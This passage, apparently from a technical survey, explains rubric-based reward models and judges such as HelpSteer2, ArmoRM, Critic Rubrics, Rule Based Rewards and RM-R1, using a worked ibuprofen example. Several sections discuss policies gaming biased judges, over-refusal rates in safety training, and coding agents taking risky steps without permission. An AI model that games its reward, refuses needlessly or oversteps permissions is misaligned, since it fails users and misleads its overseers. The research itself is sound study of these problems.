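A judge that learns from a single teacher can inherit that teacher's mistakes. R3 could filter them out because its examples already had labels, but few datasets have a label for each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead had several leading models apply the same rubric to each response and used the median of their marks as the label. Suppose three teachers mark the bleeding criterion in response A as 1, 1 and 0, and the 0 is a mistake. The median is still 1, whereas the mistake would pull an average down to 0.67.

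Their judge helps train vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When a program can check the relevant fact, as it could for "states the maximum daily dose", the judge only copies the value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. For criteria that require interpretation, such as "uses plain language", the judge itself gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1.

Yu and colleagues also limit what the judge can see. They hide the correct value when the judge is extracting a value from a response, because the judge might copy the correct value instead of reading the response. They hide the image too, because a judge that could work out the answer from it might credit a response that never stated the answer.

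The judge is trained by reinforcement learning with two rewards. One is for producing output in a valid format with every field present. The other is the share of criteria on which the judge's extracted value or mark is correct. Its written reasoning is not rewarded, because no program can check it. The trained judge reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria in a held-out test set. Since the training ignores the reasoning, this accuracy does not show that the reasoning explains the marks.

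This choice of training method conflicts with the mR3 team's finding that reinforcement learning was less effective than supervised fine-tuning. The difference may arise because an R3-style judge gives only one verdict per example, which carries little information as a reward, while the judge of Yu and colleagues can be right or wrong on each criterion in a rubric.

Partial credit is also a problem because a mark of 0.5 can hide a serious omission. Yu and colleagues limit the effect of partial credit when they combine the marks into a reward for the policy. They accept a response that only partly meets one essential criterion, but set the whole reward to zero if it only partly meets two or fails one.

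### When the wording changes the verdict

A judge that follows a written rubric should give the same verdict when the rubric is reworded without changing its meaning, but judges often don't. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared several scoring methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, on an original rubric, the same rubric with its criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Results tended to shift the most for methods that gave the model the rubric as written. RULERS was the most stable method. It converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification before scoring and adjusts the scores afterwards to match the expected distribution, without training the judge.

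Chen and colleagues cite Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), who found that small changes in a rubric's wording also altered the verdicts of safety judges, even when the behaviour under review stayed the same. A developer who tidies up the phrasing of "warns of the bleeding risk" in a reward model's rubric may therefore unknowingly change what the policy is trained to do.

The obvious remedy is to vary the rubric's wording during training. R3 does this with three phrasings and mR3 with paraphrased rubrics, but R3's main ablation study does not isolate the effect. mR3 provides indirect evidence, because translation changes a rubric's wording drastically. Before training, its smallest model did noticeably worse with translated instructions and rubrics than with English ones, and multilingual training closed much of that gap. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) go further with a curriculum for safety judges that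 starts with reliable rubrics and gradually adds more varied formulations. Chen and colleagues report that this improves consistency between rubrics, but do not say by how much.

Consistency is a limited goal because a judge that follows any rubric faithfully will also follow a misleading one. C2 tries to solve this problem through its training reward.

### Judges that favour their own family

Language models tend to prefer text that they or closely related models wrote. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that most judges did this even on tasks with objective criteria, including programming problems and instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify. Asking the judges to reason for longer did not reduce the bias. It was considerably worse when judges compared two responses directly than when they marked responses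 against criteria, but marking against criteria was not clearly better than giving an overall score.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges used five criteria to rank anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families placed the same answers. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own family when they ranked answers on overall quality alone, so the rubric was not the cause. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no such preference when judges graded with a rubric, but it included only one model from each family, which is too few to generalise from.

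These experiments used general-purpose models as judges, not models trained for the purpose, but a trained judge could inherit the risk from its teacher. If GPT-4o overrates answers written in its own style, a probe trained on its labels may learn the same bias, and a policy trained against that probe could then raise its reward by imitating GPT-4o.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges, each from a different family, reduced the bias. The median over several teachers that Yu and colleagues use should have a similar effect on training labels if the teachers come from different families. Another approach is to train the bias out of the judge. Chen and colleagues describe how FairJudge does this in three stages: supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to follow criteria, training on preferred and rejected judgments makes it less sensitive to irrelevant features,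 and GRPO rewards consistent verdicts across evaluation formats. Their account gives no measured effect for FairJudge either, so the evidence is currently stronger for voting than for retraining.

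## Criterion scores as prediction targets

Developers can build a rubric's criteria into the reward model's output rather than its input. The model then receives only the prompt and the response, returns one score per criterion, and takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary scalar reward model.

With a small change to the network, the extra layer on top of the language model produces k numbers, one for each criterion, instead of a single score. It computes them as Wᵀh, where h is the model's internal state vector at the last token and W is a matrix of learned weights.

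### Squared error on the ibuprofen example

Training requires responses that a person or a strong model has already scored on the criteria. The usual loss is the mean squared error between the predictions p and the targets t:

loss = ((p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)² + … + (pₖ − tₖ)²) / k

Response A meets the first two criteria of the ibuprofen rubric, the bleeding warning and the referral, and fails the other two, so its targets are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3:

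loss = (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.3²) / 4 = (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.075

More than half of this loss comes from the referral criterion, so training corrects that prediction most strongly. A label that records only that A beat B could not show which criterion was predicted wrongly. Weighted by the rubric's 5, 3, 2 and 1, the predictions average 0.64 and the true marks average 0.73.

### HelpSteer2

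Good targets are expensive to collect. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate responses from 0 to 4 on five fixed attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed widely about its helpfulness. The team discarded about half of the annotations and kept 21,362 responses, two for each prompt.

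Even then, the attributes differed in reliability. The team measured annotator agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final data. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.43, so their scores are much noisier targets.

Wang, Dong and colleagues added a five-output layer to Llama 3 70B and trained the model on HelpSteer2 with squared error. It picked the better response in 88.8% of pairs on RewardBench, averaged over the benchmark's four main categories. The same base model reached only 66.1% when they trained it on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes but one annotator per response. Training on separate attribute scores therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra annotators,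 though, because HelpSteer2 also has different prompts and more varied responses from stronger models.

Wang, Dong and colleagues point out another advantage of ratings on a fixed scale over preference pairs. A predicted 4 for correctness is meant to represent the same standard for every prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss, which is used to train on preference pairs, depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 4 on a medical question may indicate a worse answer than a score of 2 on a request for a poem.

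To train a policy, the team still had to turn the five predictions into one reward:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. Complexity and verbosity received no weight, but the model still learned to predict them. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a separate output for verbosity helps the model distinguish length from quality. This is plausible, but their comparison of datasets doesn't test it.

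### ArmoRM

Fixed weights suit some prompts better than others, because safety should count heavily for a question about blood thinners and hardly at all for a request to solve an equation. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, sets the weights separately for each prompt.

It predicts 19 scores from eight datasets. Five are HelpSteer's attributes, five are general qualities from UltraFeedback, such as honesty, and five concern code. Another is a safety label, and the other three are overall quality scores, one of them from the data used to train Prometheus. The team rescaled all the ratings to a range of 0 to 1. Most examples had ratings from only one dataset, so the team left the missing ones out of the loss. They kept similar attributes separate, such as the two versions of helpfulness,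 because different judges had applied different rubrics. People rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

A second, smaller network, the gating network, receives the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉

where g is a weight and r′ is a predicted score after a correction for length. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two scores, safety and helpfulness, and that response A gets 0.9 and 0.6 while response B gets 0.3 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by 0.81 to 0.45. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B wins by 0.70 to 0.66. The gating network never receives the responses, so it cannot favour one of them by choosing different weights for each.

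The correction is necessary because most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights would have passed this bias on to the final score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

They chose each λ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correlation may not be zero for individual prompts or on other kinds of data.

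ArmoRM's developers trained its parts in stages. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, which had been trained on preference pairs in an earlier project that several of them had worked on. They froze that model and fitted the 19-output layer by squared error, although the paper's formula for this stage also allows the language model's parameters to change. They then froze the 19-output layer too and trained only the gating network, using the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets. Because the language model was frozen, training took so little compute that a CPU could fit the 19-output layer and the gating network needed only one GPU.

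ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the preference-trained model it was built on. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat comparisons (65.1% to 76.8%) and reasoning (86.4% to 97.3%), while accuracy on easier chat comparisons fell slightly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not compare the gating network's prompt-dependent weights with fixed weights, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the prompt-dependent weights contributed. The gating network was also trained on 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step mathematical reasoning, which could explain part of the gain in reasoning.

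HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM both date from 2024 and have since been used mainly in other research. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reused the HelpSteer2 ratings to test whether a model can aim for a chosen combination of attributes. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used ArmoRM's 19 outputs as separate goals for a small policy and evaluated it on five of them, three of which were not used in its training. Reward models have mostly moved towards written reasoning, as in most of the reward model methods that Liu and colleagues list. Two newer methods still predict numbers, but each changes what the model has to predict.

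### Critic Rubrics

Companies that run coding agents have many records of their agents' work but rarely know whether the work was good. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used criterion scores to make the unlabelled records useful. It divided conversations with the OpenHands coding agent into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent declared itself finished.

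Their preferred measure of success was code survival, the share of lines written in a segment that remained in the final version of the project. Only about 4% of segments had this label. 6% had a simpler label, whether the project accepted the proposed change.

To fill the gap, OpenAI's o3 marked every segment on 24 features:

- Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action at least three times, or taking risky steps without permission.
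- Nine describe the user's next message, if there was one. They include its overall sentiment, corrections, complaints and requests to undo the work.
- Two record technical failures and distinguish those the agent caused from those it did not.

The team withheld the outcomes from o3 so that its marks could not simply repeat them. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic model to predict the 24 features and the probability of success. The critic could still learn about the features from segments with no known outcome. It ranks several attempts at a task using only the predicted probability of success, so the rubric affects what the critic learns but is not used to calculate the final score.

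The table compares critics trained to predict code survival. The middle column gives the chance that the critic scores a random success above a random failure in real use. Guessing would give 0.50. The last column gives the share of 148 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench on which the critic's top choice was a success. Each task had eight attempts, some of which succeeded and some of which failed.

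| Training data and target | Real-world outcomes | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Code survival only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Features and survival, success = all lines survived | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Features and survival, success = at least half survived | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Features and survival, squared error on the share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

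Adding the features raised the best-of-eight result by 10.2 points over training on survival alone. Over all 500 benchmark tasks, including those where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, the difference was 3 points (77.8% versus 74.8%). The features also made the critic's performance depend less on which model the agent used. When ranking four attempts, the critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5. With the features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

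The features' benefit in real use is much less certain. They raised the middle column from 0.65 to 0.69 under the strictest definition of success, but lowered it under the other two. They also lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 when the target was whether the project accepted the change. One critic predicted real outcomes barely better than guessing (0.54) but still chose well on the benchmark.

One possible reason is that the features were more weakly linked to success in real use than on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, success was 21 percentage points less common when o3 had marked the implementation as incomplete. In real use, it was one point more common, a difference that could easily be chance. Segments in which the agent kept repeating a failed action even succeeded 6 points more often. A user's request to remove or undo the work did have a clear negative link, with a 13-point lower success rate.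 Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker links to noisy outcome labels and the difficulty of assigning credit within long conversations.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also used the critic to choose training examples for another coding model. After training on these examples, the model solved 47.8% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 46.6% before training and 46.2% after training on randomly chosen examples. Selecting segments whose code had survived gave 50.4%, so real outcomes are still the better guide where they are available.

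### MR-RML

In the methods so far, the layer on top of the language model fixes the number of outputs. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MR-RML, which instead represents each dimension of a rubric as a direction.

The training data is largely synthetic. Language models write medical questions, a rubric for each question, and answers of different quality. Some of the poor answers have a deliberate fault, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction. A strong judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on every dimension of the rubric. For each dimension, the team selects the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring one, and one in between. The reward model learns the order of these three answers rather than their scores, so its training is closer to learning from preference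 pairs than to regression.

A shared network turns the question and an answer into a vector o, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. It also turns the question and a description of the dimension, such as medication safety, into a vector v. Dividing v by its length gives a direction e of length 1. Two quantities describe the answer's position:

projection: s = o · e

deviation: d = ‖o − s e‖

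The projection measures how far the answer's vector extends along the rubric direction, and the deviation measures how far it lies to the side. Better answers should have a larger projection and a smaller deviation, so the loss has a part for each:

L = α[−ln σ(s_good − s_middle) − ln σ(s_middle − s_poor)] + (1 − α)[−ln σ(d_poor − d_middle) − ln σ(d_middle − d_good)]

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. As an example with two numbers per vector, suppose the safety description is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so e = (0.6, 0.8). If response A is (2, 3), its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and its deviation is 0.2. If response B is (2, 0), its projection is 1.2 and its deviation is 1.6. A has the larger projection and the smaller deviation, so the model correctly places it ahead on both measures. For this pair, the projection term is −ln σ(3.6 − 1.2) = 0.09, and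 the deviation term is −ln σ(1.6 − 0.2) = 0.22.

The second part of the loss may have a drawback, because one vector has to represent an answer's quality on every dimension. If the directions for safety and plain language are at right angles, moving an answer's vector towards plain language also moves it away from safety. The loss then penalises the answer on safety even though it is just as safe. Training could avoid this conflict by bringing the two directions closer together, but that would make the dimensions less distinct.

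Jin and colleagues report no experiment that would settle this. They added up the dimension scores and used the total as the reward for training Qwen3-32B with GRPO. The resulting policy scored 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hardest 1,000 questions, relative improvements of 45% and 85% over the original model. But the policy had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on the best synthetic answers, which could account for part of the gain. They also claim that the geometric method does much better than conventional reward model training, but give no figures for that comparison and no preference accuracy for the reward model. The scores show that the full pipeline can produce a strong medical model, but they are weak evidence for the projection itself.

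### Fixed dimensions, correlated ratings and missing reasons

A reward model with one output per criterion cannot assess anything its designers left out. HelpSteer2 has no safety score, so a model trained on it has no output for marking a missing bleeding warning as a safety problem. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues that it is hard to approximate complex reward functions with fixed rubrics. Critic Rubrics includes an output for agent faults outside its list, but the critic's predictions for it were slightly worse than guessing (0.47), on only 13 examples. MR-RML takes descriptions of dimensions as input, so it could in principle accept a new dimension, but Jin and colleagues report no test of this.

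Dimensions can also become obsolete. In HelpSteer2, the average coherence rating was already 3.64 out of 4, because the models that wrote the responses were almost always coherent. A score that is high for nearly every response does little to separate good responses from bad ones.

Another problem is that correlated ratings make the separate outputs less independent than they look. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer, so either rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. The overlap may be genuine, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful, or it may partly reflect the halo effect. Either way, the weights of 0.65 and 0.8 in NVIDIA's formula largely count the same quality twice. ArmoRM's correction removes only the correlation with verbosity, not the overlap between other criteria.

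Finally, as with a probe, the scores show which dimension was low but not why. A score of 0.3 for safety does not reveal that response B never mentions bleeding. Interpretability tools can help only a little. *reward-lens* (2026) reports the layer at which a reward model's preference between two responses reaches half its final strength. That layer was about 90% of the way through a conventional scalar model, and earlier but much less consistent in ArmoRM. This measurement shows where in the network a preference forms, but not which sentence in the response caused it.

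In Critic Rubrics, the instructions for o3 required a short justification for every fault it marked, with a quotation or an error message as evidence. Training discarded these justifications. The trained critic predicts the same features in about 1 second per segment instead of 17, but it returns only the numbers.

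## Learning how much each criterion counts

In the ibuprofen example, both responses have the referral, but only response A has the bleeding warning, and only response B has the alternative and the plain language. If all four criteria count equally, B wins by 0.75 to 0.50. With the weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, A wins by 0.73 to 0.55.

Developers can set the weights by hand, or they can keep the judge fixed and learn them from comparisons. An annotator's preference for A says something precise about them. Subtracting B's total from A's leaves

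w(bleeding) − w(alternative) − w(plain language)

because the referral appears in both responses and cancels out. A wins only if the bleeding warning outweighs the other two criteria together. Every further comparison adds a constraint of this kind. ArmoRM's gating network learns weights too, but for scores that the same reward model predicts. In the methods below, a separate judge supplies the marks.

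### Rule Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to control when and how a chat model refuses requests. Human preference labels had caused problems with this. In one experiment, annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which was useless to people outside the US.

The method starts from a written policy that assigns each request a response type: a firm refusal, a gentler refusal for users in distress, or compliance. The team broke this policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology or criticises the user. The probability that a grader model gives to "yes" for each proposition becomes a feature x of the response. Other features combine several propositions into classes that range from ideal to disallowed. There are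 20 features for firm refusals, 23 for gentle ones and 18 for compliance.

The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score of an ordinary reward model, which the team had trained only on comparisons of helpfulness:

R(total) = R(reward model) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To fit the weights, the team needed responses of known rank. They had a model write four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a firm refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and a response with the forbidden content. The policy's own rules determined the ranking, so annotators did not have to compare anything. Training then minimised a hinge loss, averaged over pairs:

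loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss reaches zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2 to a response with forbidden content and 1 to an ideal refusal. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If the rules' weighted features add 1.5 to the refusal and take 1 from the other response, the totals become 2.5 and 1, and the loss is zero. The right weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model whose scores they correct.

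Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

The table compares three policies. Members of the research team evaluated the responses without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

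| Reward used in training | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness and Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

A separate test used 790 unsafe prompts from real users. The safety classifier Llama Guard rated 95.2% of responses safe for the model trained with Rule Based Rewards, compared with 85.7% for the model trained only for helpfulness and 98.8% for the model trained on human labels. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards was slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels, but it made far fewer needless refusals.

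However, the first version of the human-label baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the training data for such requests included a low-ranked refusal. The team fixed the data by hand, but the policy still refused too often. A better-balanced dataset might have closed more of the gap.

Fitting the weights contributed less to the success than the propositions did. In a test with a medium-sized policy, fitted weights reached an F1 of 94.1%, evenly spaced hand-set weights reached 93.1%, and the same hand-set weights multiplied by ten reached 92.9%. These differences were roughly one standard error. Fitting made more difference to the wording of refusals. With fitted weights, 76.7% of refusals had the ideal style, compared with 2.9% for the original hand-set weights and 67.5% for the multiplied ones. The original hand-set weights were probably too small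 to overcome the helpfulness score. The grader's accuracy also mattered. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused safe requests more often.

### From fixed rules to changing rubrics

OpenAI used the same propositions for every prompt of a given type, so it could fit each weight on thousands of examples. Most later work uses instance-specific rubrics, in which a criterion may occur only once, and one example is not enough to fit a weight.

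One remedy is to pool similar criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that groups criteria by their role and by four levels of severity, from nice-to-have to contraindication. Each group shares an adjustment τ, which changes the base weight ω for its severity level:

w = ω × e^τ

At the end of each training stage, a separate grading pass measures which groups the policy still fails, and the method shifts weight towards them. The adjustments average zero, so the overall scale of the reward doesn't change. Rule Based Rewards, by contrast, fixed the weights before the policy began to learn.

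Another remedy is to predict the weights. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with a hinge loss, following Mu and colleagues. The network takes the judge's scores and each criterion's type, and outputs a positive weight for each criterion. They tested it with two judges and five ways of transforming the scores. In nine of the ten combinations, the predicted weights put more groups of responses in exactly the right order than equal weights did, though the gain was usually less than two points. The benchmark's official weights did worse than equal weights in four of the ten.

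That comparison is unfair to the official weights. Fan and colleagues defined the right order by how many criteria a response meets, regardless of their importance, so B would rank above A. In this test, the learned weights can correct the judge's uneven confidence. Suppose the judge's average score for the bleeding criterion is 0.9 when a response meets it and 0.1 when it does not, while the averages for plain language are 0.6 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so the bleeding warning has four times the influence even if the nominal weights are equal. Fan and colleagues call the gap between a criterion's two averages its reward gain.

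With Mistral-7B as the judge, equalising the gains reduced the share of groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the correction used the true labels. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores.

### LLM-Rubric

Raters can agree on every criterion and still differ on how much each one matters. They also use rating scales differently. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft trained a calibration network to predict each rater's scores instead of the average. The raters assessed conversations in which a chatbot answered questions about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They answered eight questions on qualities such as conciseness and citation use, and a ninth on overall satisfaction, scored from 1 to 4.

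GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same nine questions, and the team recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. A single score would not show, for example, that the model gave 2 and 3 similar probabilities. All these probabilities are the input to the calibration network, which has two hidden layers. Each layer uses the weights W + Wᵃ, where W is shared by all raters and Wᵃ is specific to rater a. The network outputs the probability that rater a would give each score. The predicted rating is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 3.0.

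Training first covers all nine questions and then concentrates on overall satisfaction. It used 741 ratings that 24 raters gave to synthetic conversations, and the final test used 223 conversations with real users. In that test, the network's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.42 points and its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.35, compared with 0.90 and 0.14 for GPT-3.5's own rating of satisfaction. Removing the rater-specific weights raised the error to 0.60 and lowered the correlation to 0.20, a larger loss than from removing any other part of the network's design.

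The network's errors look better than its correlations. Always guessing the average rating gave an error of 0.82. The network halved that error on the synthetic conversations, which would ordinarily imply a correlation above 0.8. The reported correlation was only 0.40, and the mismatch may arise because the two measures group the ratings differently. Correlation is the safer measure for judging a reward, because a reward has to rank responses.

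The main weakness was the answers fed into the network. When Hashemi and colleagues supplied a rater's own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation on real conversations rose to 0.72. They did not train a text generator on the predicted scores, and they warn that the predictions may become less reliable once people or models write texts to score well.

### Rubric Response Theory

Two students with the same number of correct answers on an exam may differ in ability, because some questions are harder than others. Item response theory accounts for this statistically. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rubrics under the name Rubric Response Theory. The method treats each criterion as an exam question and uses the verdicts to help estimate each response's unknown quality, z.

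The two-parameter model gives the probability that a response passes a criterion:

P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with quality around b, so a criterion with low discrimination gives nearly the same result for good and poor responses.

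The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero. If that distribution has a variance of 1, the reward is the z that maximises

ln P(verdict 1 | z) + … + ln P(verdict k | z) − z²/2

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, warning of bleeding and naming an alternative, each worth one point and each with a discrimination of 1. Few responses warn of bleeding, so that criterion has a difficulty of 2. Naming an alternative has a difficulty of 0. A response of average quality has a 2% chance of warning of bleeding and a 50% chance of naming an alternative.

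| Response | Bleeding warning (b = 2) | Alternative (b = 0) | Points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | 1 of 2 | 0.62 |
| B | fail | pass | 1 of 2 | 0.43 |

Point totals give the two responses the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the difference between them. The item response model gives A a higher score, because passing a hard criterion is strong evidence of quality, and failing one only weakly suggests that a response is bad.

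However, a criterion's difficulty does not measure its importance. If most responses warned of bleeding and few named an alternative, the difficulties would be reversed and B would get 0.62, although the warning would matter just as much to the patient. The estimate does not use the points that a clinician assigned to each criterion. The result also depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, which is equally common in item response theory, A and B would tie.

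A new rubric has no history of passes and failures from which to estimate a and b. Yazdani and colleagues therefore train a network to predict both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and they keep updating it with the latest verdicts as the policy improves. The predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed ones, so the text is at best a rough guide to difficulty.

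To test the estimates, the researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. They measured how often a random pass got a higher prediction than a random failure. This rose from 69.3% with a plain average of the other verdicts to 79.5% with the full model. Nearly all of the gain came from estimating each criterion's difficulty, since setting every discrimination to 1 still gave 79.4%. When the test compared only responses judged on the same criterion, the full model and the plain average both scored 65.8%. The full model therefore accounted better for how hard each criterion was, without improving predictions of which responses would pass a given criterion.

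With eight responses per medical prompt, the reward did reduce the share of tied pairs, from 5.8% to 3.6%. The share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met across four datasets was 1.7 percentage points higher after training with this reward than after training with point totals. For two other policies the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each figure comes from a single training run.

The clearer benefit is that the method needs fewer judge calls. Judging a criterion that every response is sure to pass or fail adds no information about quality. Fisher information measures how much information a verdict is expected to add, and it is highest when the chance of passing is 50%. The method judges the most informative criterion for the whole group of responses, updates the quality estimates, and then chooses the next criterion. With half the criteria judged, the policy's average score stayed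 within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric, and a training step on the medical and science data took 24% to 29% less time than with full judging.

This saving is risky for safety criteria. In the example above, for a response of average quality, the verdict on the alternative gives about five times as much information as the verdict on the bleeding warning. A method that can check only one criterion would therefore not check for the warning.

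### Missing criteria and vetoes

Weights cannot make up for a missing criterion. If the rubric omits the bleeding warning, A meets one of the three remaining criteria and B meets all three. No positive weights can then rank A first, and neither can Rubric Response Theory, because passing an extra criterion always raises its estimate. In LLM-Rubric's experiments on real data, removing the question about whether citations were present cut the correlation with raters from 0.35 to 0.08, even though the other eight questions remained. Rule Based Rewards has a partial safeguard because it also uses an ordinary reward model, which may reward something the rules omit.

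A weighted sum also cannot represent a veto. A very large weight on the bleeding warning would rank every response that includes it above every response that omits it, but a response without the warning would still earn its usual credit for plain language. If none of the sampled responses mentioned bleeding, GRPO would reinforce the one that scored highest on the other criteria. Under a veto, A keeps its 0.73 and B gets 0. If every response in a group omits the warning, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group.

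Several non-linear rules are compromises. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), for instance, proposes using a graph of dependencies between criteria to adjust the judge's scores before they are added up. Credit for explaining how serious the bleeding could be might then depend on whether the response mentions bleeding.

Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores by sorting all the judge's scores for a group of responses into a low and a high cluster, taking the median of each, and moving any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer one. The method needs no labels, and with Mistral-7B it raised the share of groups of responses ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 77.2%. But it limits how far any one criterion can move the total, whereas a veto requires one criterion to be able to override the others.

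*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a veto. It divides a rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. A response also loses a group's credit if it commits a failure specified for that group, such as delaying urgent care. If the bleeding warning and the referral form one group and the other two criteria form another, A still scores 8/11 = 0.73, but B falls from 0.55 to 3/11 = 0.27.

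The experiments behind this design compared policies on physician-written medical criteria not used in training. Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training on a weighted sum and 36.8 after training on the grouped rubric. Changing the weights in the sum did not prevent the drop. The grouped rubric still adds up the group scores, so a policy can make up for a failed safety group with credit from an easier one.

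## Reward models that write their own rubric

A judge that follows a given rubric needs someone to supply a rubric for every prompt. Many newer reward models write their own. A rubric generator writes the criteria and a judge applies them, and the two can be the same model or separate models.

Few datasets contain good rubrics, but preference pairs are plentiful, so developers usually rely on the preference label. As with other trained judges, the system receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric that puts most of its weight on the bleeding warning leads the judge to pick response A, which the annotator preferred. But a rubric that requires "precise medical terms" also leads the judge to pick A, because A's wording is more technical, so the system receives the same reward for either rubric.

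### One model for both steps: RM-R1

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write the rubric, the comparison and the verdict. The model receives a question and two responses, and first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety questions, it writes criteria specific to the question, gives each a weight and justifies its choices. It then compares the responses, quoting from them, and names the better one. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution, without writing a rubric.

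RM-R1's training began with distillation. A stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given a preference pair with its label and wrote reasoning to justify the label. RM-R1 learned to reproduce about 8,700 of these texts. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward was 1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise, regardless of the rubric. Adding a reward for correct formatting made no significant difference.

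The table shows how the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version on RewardBench rose as the team added each part of the method.

| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
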